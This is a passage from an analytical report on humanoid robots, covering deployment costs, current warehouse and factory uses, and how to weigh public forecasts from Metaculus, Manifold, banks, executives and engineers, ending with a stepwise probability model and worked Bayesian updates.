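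Set-up costs matter most when jobs change. If the warehouse gave the robot a new job every year and paid $45,000 each time, set-up would cost $9 an hour instead of $3. Even with Ultra's level of help, a half-speed robot would then cost slightly more than a person. If each new job cost only $5,000 to set up, set-up would cost $1 an hour. Generalist's and Skild's claims about learning from one demonstration are therefore commercially important, although the warehouse would still have to pay for any new shelving or safety enclosure.

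A very fast robot can make more mistakes and still be useful. According to company data that Korn Ferry cites, Ambi's parcel sorters handle more than 1,200 packages an hour with 99% accuracy, which means about 12 errors an hour. Galbot's pharmacy robot took about 40 seconds per box, or about 90 boxes an hour, when Understanding AI saw it in May. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast.

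Some suppliers lease their robots, which spares the customer the upfront cost and leaves more of the risk with the supplier. Turf Tank, founded in 2018, leases robots that paint lines on sports fields. Each costs about $6,000 a year, and more than 5,000 are in use. The company succeeded with a robot that does one simple outdoor job and doesn't need hands.

### Where humanoids work now

Few companies publish how many humanoids they have at each site, and most projects in factories and warehouses are still tests.

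The best-documented projects each involve a single repetitive task. In November 2025, Agility said its robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Agility's deployed humanoids work autonomously but inside enclosures. The same month, Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW's factory in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. CATL's humanoids and Galbot's pharmacy robot also do one job each.

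Understanding AI notes that companies look for jobs that vary too much for conventional automation but not too much for current AI. It cites Chris Paxton, who finds that a large share of humanoid deployments involve one of four jobs: moving fairly rigid objects, turning packages the right way round, packing boxes and folding clothes.

Deployment in homes is further behind. A couple of companies, including 1X, have said they will start putting robots into homes by the end of 2026. Understanding AI expects these deployments to be very limited and some to depend heavily on teleoperation. Teleoperation also raises a privacy problem in homes that it doesn't raise in warehouses, because a remote operator can see inside the customer's home.

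Even good robots may be slow to sell in large numbers. Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer at Agility, argues that few sites need thousands of humanoids. If a typical site needed 50, a manufacturer would have to find 20,000 sites to sell a million robots. If a team of engineers could prepare six sites a year, a thousand teams would need more than three years to prepare them all, however fast factories could build the robots.

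One reply is that a general-purpose robot can do many jobs. A warehouse that needs 50 robots to move bins might need 500 if they could also pack boxes, unload lorries and clean the floor. A smaller business that could not keep a robot busy with one task might buy one that could do ten. Jagdeep Singh, chief executive of the start-up Rhoda AI, told Understanding AI that his company was working on more than 100 uses in manufacturing and warehousing.

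The reply is sound if the same robot can switch between jobs cheaply. Today each new use typically needs a lot of set-up and training, so 100 uses are closer to 100 separate engineering projects than to one large market. Wise's objection will be much weaker once customers start giving robots new jobs without calling the supplier's engineers.

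## What forecasters predict and how to weigh it

Most public forecasts about robots come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines the probabilities or dates its users submit into one prediction. On Manifold, users bet play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability.

The most specific questions belong to a robotics series that Epoch AI runs on Metaculus. In October 2026, users of Metaculus expected robots on sale to be able to assemble IKEA furniture by late 2029 and a personal computer a few months later. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) gives dates for a robot that changes nappies and for a general household robot. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* combines a price limit with the ability to learn from video. Two Manifold questions have 2030 in their titles: Manifold's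 *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st* and Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?*

| Question | Forecast | Made in | People | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will robots on sale be able to build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | October 2026 | 32 | Metaculus |
| When will robots on sale be able to build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | October 2026 | 23 | Metaculus |
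| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | October 2026 | 16 | Metaculus |
| When will a reliable and general household robot be developed? | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038) | 2024 or later | 53 | Metaculus |
| When will a robot on general sale reliably and safely change a nappy unassisted? | July 2041 | 2024 or later | 18 | Metaculus |
| Will a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | July 2026 | 112 | Metaculus |
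| Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before 2030? | 49% | December 2025 | 640 | Manifold |
| Will robots on sale assemble most IKEA furniture, using the printed instructions, before 2030? | 40% | November 2025 | 55 | Manifold |

The dates are medians. Where Metaculus gives a range, forecasters see a 25% chance that the event comes before the range and a 25% chance that it comes after.

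So few people answered the Epoch AI questions that a handful of newcomers can move the result. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had 19 forecasters and a predicted date of August 2030. By October, four more people had joined and the predicted date was six months earlier. On Manifold, the estimated chance that robots would be able to assemble furniture was 30% in October 2025 and 40% a month later, also with four more people. The deadline for the Manifold question is ambiguous by a year, because its title says "before 2030" but, under its rules, the answer depends on what robots can do in December 2030.

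Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. The Metaculus range for a household robot implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030, while Manifold gives 49% on a question with nearly the same title. In October 2025, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) predicted sales of about 3.5 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031, but IDC expects shipments of 750,000 humanoids for all purposes in 2030. If shipments grow to that level from about 55,000 in 2026, by the same percentage each year, the five-year total will be about 1.5 million.

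### Why two forecasts moved in opposite directions

Forecasters have become more confident about cheap robots that learn from video. The probability on Metaculus rose from 42% in October 2025, when 70 people had made forecasts (Metaculus, *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers*, 2024), to 74% by July 2026. On Manifold, however, the probability of a reliable household robot before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December.

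One number can be much higher than the other because of how the questions are worded. The Metaculus title requires that the robot be cheap and able to learn from video, but it sets no success rate, so a cheap robot that watched a video and then failed half the time might qualify. Metaculus users note that many robots already cost less than $20,000, and they count uncertainty about the criteria as a reason to expect a "yes".

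To count in Manifold's market, a robot has to do at least five kinds of household chore, find its way around homes with several floors, and take no more than about five times as long as a person. It can't need human rescue in more than 5% of attempts, and independent reviews or case studies have to confirm how it performs in real homes. It doesn't have to be affordable, and one trader thought the robot most likely to qualify was a single laboratory machine that cost $1 million to run.

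Reliability is the difficult part. Figure's robots failed 44% of attempts at whole tasks in unfamiliar homes. For that rate to fall to 5% by the end of 2029, it would have to halve about once a year. Generalist has reported much faster improvement, but on tasks its robots had practised.

Timing helps explain why the forecast fell on Manifold and rose on Metaculus. Wording can't explain the changes, because the questions stayed the same. Most of Manifold's fall came early, with the probability already down to 52% in July 2025. Most of the rise on Metaculus came after October 2025, when Physical Intelligence completed most of Holson's challenges and released π0.7. Neither forecast moved much in the few months when the two series overlap. Both groups may have become gloomier in early 2025 and more hopeful in 2026. The Metaculus question also gained 42 forecasters, who may have been more optimistic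 than the first 70.

Manifold's starting point was also unusually high. According to one trader's comment there, the probability had earlier climbed from 40% to 60%. Other traders complained that they had run out of play money, and one would have pushed the probability up to 70% with an unlimited supply. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that long-running markets can also be inaccurate because few people want to lock up their money for years.

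### Why the experts' AGI date doesn't help

The best-known expert forecast is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median estimate for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039.

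These dates don't cover robots. The institute defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. That includes accountants' work but not plumbers'. AGI could therefore arrive while robots still can't fit a tap. Robots could also do most warehouse work before AGI arrives, if AI were still too weak at one office job to meet the definition. The AGI date therefore doesn't set an earliest or latest date for capable robots.

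To answer the question, forecasters must also predict what the panel will believe, which can differ from what is true. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after a reader found an error in how it handled a question of this kind.

The panel also answered a more relevant question, which was when software will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The experts' median date is 2030, and the superforecasters' is 2028. If catching up means matching software's level, robots in the mid-2030s will probably have to match software that is much more capable than today's.

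### Banks, companies and engineers

Investment banks publish the largest forecasts. According to Oxford Economics, Goldman Sachs expects humanoid sales to reach $38 billion by 2035, while Morgan Stanley forecasts a $5 trillion market by mid-century. The market would have to grow 38% a year for 15 years to get from the first figure to the second. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoids by 2060.

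Banks earn fees when robotics companies sell shares, so they benefit when investors are enthusiastic about robotics. They also forecast sales, which show little about what robots can do. Goldman Sachs's forecast of $38 billion in sales would equal about 2.5 million robots at $15,000 each, whether the robots packed boxes or entertained shoppers.

Bank of America's report cites Counterpoint's projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories will account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027. But by Counterpoint's own count, factories and warehouses took less than 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026.

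Company leaders' forecasts vary widely. The chief executive of Neura Robotics claims that robots will take over every physical task within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, although in July 2025 he gave a date of 2035. In CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?*, a Chinese robotics chairman says in March 2026 that robots could break through to mass adoption in two years, while an expert at the phone maker Vivo expects it to take closer to ten years. A Baidu executive on the same panel thought robot bodies still lacked stability, durability and dexterity.

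Engineers tend to be more cautious. The software company SoftServe asked its robotics engineers when robots would become a normal part of life in ordinary households. According to 24 Техно's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя*, 44% said five to ten years and 41% said more than ten. If the rest all expected it sooner, and the five-to-ten-year answers were evenly spread, the median would be about nine years, or late 2035. The engineers expect specialised machines to come first, and 27% chose a gardening robot as the most likely successor to the robot vacuum.

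Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* describes a debate at a large robotics conference in China about whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority of the thousands present voted no before the debate, and even more did afterward. But the proposition was so extreme that someone could vote no and still expect robots to do a tenth of the world's manual work by 2036.

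Experienced forecasters disagree about the same occupation. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost inevitably sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy. Yann Rivière, who wrote the Epoch AI questions, points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots". It would take about 6 million if they worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed.

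### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have recently underestimated progress in software. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof.

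Superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress by the widest margin. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Forecasters have also underestimated humanoid sales and investment. In April 2025, RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) predicted shipments of just over 40,000 humanoids in 2032. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Both forecasts rested on doubts that humanoids could do useful work. Those doubts may still be justified, since most of the robots sold in 2026 went to shows, laboratories and reception desks.

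Forecasts of when robots will work unsupervised in the real world have usually been too early. Self-driving cars missed their deadlines, and Tesla has repeatedly delayed Optimus. Production targets can mislead too. Agility's factory still makes at most a twentieth of its planned output. Fortune reports that even Musk warns the Optimus rollout will be "agonizingly slow". His target for public sales is about a year away, and multiplying that by Todd's factor of one to three gives a date between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. In October 2025, the median forecast for sales to American consumers, from 161 people on Metaculus, was May 2029.

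Brooks has one of the longest personal forecasting records. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, cars and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. In mid-2026 he scored seven of them before their deadlines because he saw no prospect of the events happening in time. One was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo operates in 15 cities. Brooks counted services in which remote staff help the cars, which made his prediction easier to disprove. He had also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

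Brooks's record is good, but most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", so someone who expected nothing ever to happen would get a perfect score on them. They show that he recognises hype, but not whether he can predict when a technology will succeed. Some of his predictions also have a latest date, and at least one of those looks too optimistic. He expected a city to ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031 and now thinks that unlikely. He can also be too pessimistic, as he was about Holson's tasks.

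The record supports moving forecasts of test scores, shipments and investment to earlier dates or higher numbers, because recent forecasters set them too low. It supports later dates for forecasts of robots working without help in ordinary places, especially forecasts from companies.

### A forecast in steps

A forecast has to be specific enough for a stranger to judge. In *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*, Siegel (2015) reported a market forecast for 2020 and asked what those robots would really do. Robot vacuum cleaners could make such a forecast come true. Remote control can also make it unclear whether a forecast has come true. In Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, the question's creator ruled that 1X's home robot didn't count because people mostly controlled it remotely.

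A suitable claim about widespread use might read as follows:

> By the end of 2036, at least one million robots in paid use can each do ten or more different manual jobs that would each take a person about an hour. They succeed 95% of the time at sites new to them, a person controls them less than 1% of the time, and their work costs less than a human worker's would.

This is easier than matching skilled workers at most manual jobs. A robot could meet it without doing plumbing or caring for frail people.

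Suppose laboratory competence means completing 80% of a secret set of varied one-hour jobs in unfamiliar rooms, taking at most five times as long as a person. Starting from today's five-minute tasks, robots would reach this standard in about 2030 at the growth rate for software, or about 2036 at the rate for Tesla's cars. But robots have mostly improved on tasks they had practised, and unfamiliar rooms are harder. A reasonable estimate is a 25% chance by the end of 2030, 45% by the end of 2032 and 66% by the end of 2036. The median falls in 2033, about a year after the Metaculus median for a household robot.

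A deployment lag of three years is plausible if robots use proven hardware and owners can simplify the sites. Under Brooks's rule, the lag is ten years. Six years is a middle case and the most likely under the weights below. The lag determines how soon robots must reach laboratory competence for the claim to come true on time.

| Lag | Weight | Competence needed for 2036 | Chance | Competence needed for 2041 | Chance |
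|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | End of 2033 | 52% | End of 2038 | 72% |
| 6 years | 45% | End of 2030 | 25% | End of 2035 | 62% |
| 10 years | 30% | End of 2026 | 0% | End of 2031 | 35% |
| Weighted result | | | 24% | | 56% |

For 2036, the calculation is 0.25 × 52% + 0.45 × 25% + 0.30 × 0%, which is about 24%.

This is too pessimistic because it assumes deployment starts only after the laboratory work is finished. Companies are already building factories, testing joints and learning from customers while robot skills improve. Some work can't start early. For example, engineers can't test the final hand for wear until someone has designed it. If companies complete about a third of the deployment work in advance, the lags after competence shrink to roughly two, four and seven years.

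| Remaining lag | Weight | Competence needed for 2036 | Chance | Competence needed for 2041 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | End of 2034 | 58% | End of 2039 | 74% |
| 4 years | 45% | End of 2032 | 45% | End of 2037 | 69% |
| 7 years | 30% | End of 2029 | 15% | End of 2034 | 58% |
| Weighted result | | | 39% | | 67% |

Nobody knows how much the stages will overlap, so a sensible estimate lies between the two results, at about 30% by the end of 2036 and 60% by the end of 2041.

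These probabilities are rough. Moving all the laboratory dates two years later would lower the chance for 2036 to about 18%, and moving them two years earlier would raise it to about 46%. Someone who thinks AI will soon take over most robotics research should use earlier dates, and perhaps shorter lags for software but not for wear testing.

### Why multiplying the stages misleads

A common shortcut is to list everything that has to go right, give each item a probability and multiply. The case for a rapid transition depends on seven claims. If each has an 80% chance, multiplying gives 0.8⁷, or 21%.

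That is correct only if the claims are independent, and they aren't. Better robot models would improve transfer, attract customers and make new sites easier to set up, all at once. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of future. In one, robot learning works very well and each claim has a 97% chance. In the other, it works badly and each has a 63% chance. Every claim still has an average chance of 80%, but the chance that all seven hold is

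½ × 0.97⁷ + ½ × 0.63⁷ ≈ 42%

which is twice the answer from simple multiplication.

Multiplying probabilities can also give too high an answer. Suppose a laboratory stage and a deployment stage each take three, six or ten years with equal probability. Each is certain to finish within a decade if it starts now, so multiplying 100% by 100% gives a 100% chance that both will. But if deployment can't start until the laboratory stage ends, the real chance is 33%, because only three of the nine combinations fit into ten years (3 + 3, 3 + 6 and 6 + 3).

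The number of items on the list also affects the forecast, although it shouldn't. A forecaster who gives "good enough hands" an 80% chance might divide it into strength, touch, durability and price, and give each 90%. Multiplying these gives 66%, so the estimate falls only because the list is longer. Long lists also tend to leave out alternatives. If a robot can succeed with either touch sensors or cameras, and each independently has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%.

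Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability that customers will pay for robots should therefore be estimated for robots that already transfer their skills, and it should be higher than the probability for robots in general.

### What should change the estimate

An independent test of laboratory competence would be the most informative evidence. If a robot passed by the end of 2029, the forecast for 2036 should rise from 30% to about 80%. The tables give 70% without overlap and 100% with it, but some lags last longer than ten years. The forecast should fall to about 16% if no robot has passed by the end of 2030, and to about 5% if none has passed by the end of 2032.

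Other evidence is less direct. To judge it, a forecaster has to estimate how likely an observation is if the claim will come true and how likely it is otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives the 2036 claim a 30% chance, and thinks a household robot that meets Manifold's criteria before 2030 is 65% likely if the claim will come true and 20% likely if it won't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the claim comes true in 300. The robot appears in 195 of those and in 140 of the other 700. If the robot does appear, the chance of the claim rises from 30% to 195 out of 335, or 58%.

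The next table does the same for four observations. The percentages in its second and third columns are judgements that readers can replace with their own.

| Observation | Likelihood if the claim comes true | Likelihood if it doesn't | New forecast if observed | New forecast if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, three developers each have 1,000 paid robots doing several jobs, with remote help under 5% of the time | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% |
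| Before 2030, a household robot meets Manifold's criteria | 65% | 20% | 58% | 16% |
| By the end of 2029, a robot on sale assembles furniture it has not practised on | 70% | 40% | 43% | 18% |
| By the end of 2029, repair records show 5,000 working hours between major faults | 50% | 30% | 42% | 23% |

Another edited company video of a robot doing a new chore should barely change the forecast, because they will appear whether or not the claim comes true. Sales of humanoids for entertainment should also count for little.

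Each new forecast in the table starts from 30%, and forecasters shouldn't simply add or multiply the updates. If all four observations happened, treating them as independent would raise the forecast to 91%, which is too high because one good robot model could lead to the successes with fleets, chores and furniture. After the first of these successes, a forecaster should expect the others and raise the forecast by less when they happen. The repair records would still be more informative than the rest because they also depend on how long parts such as gearboxes last, which a better model can't fix.
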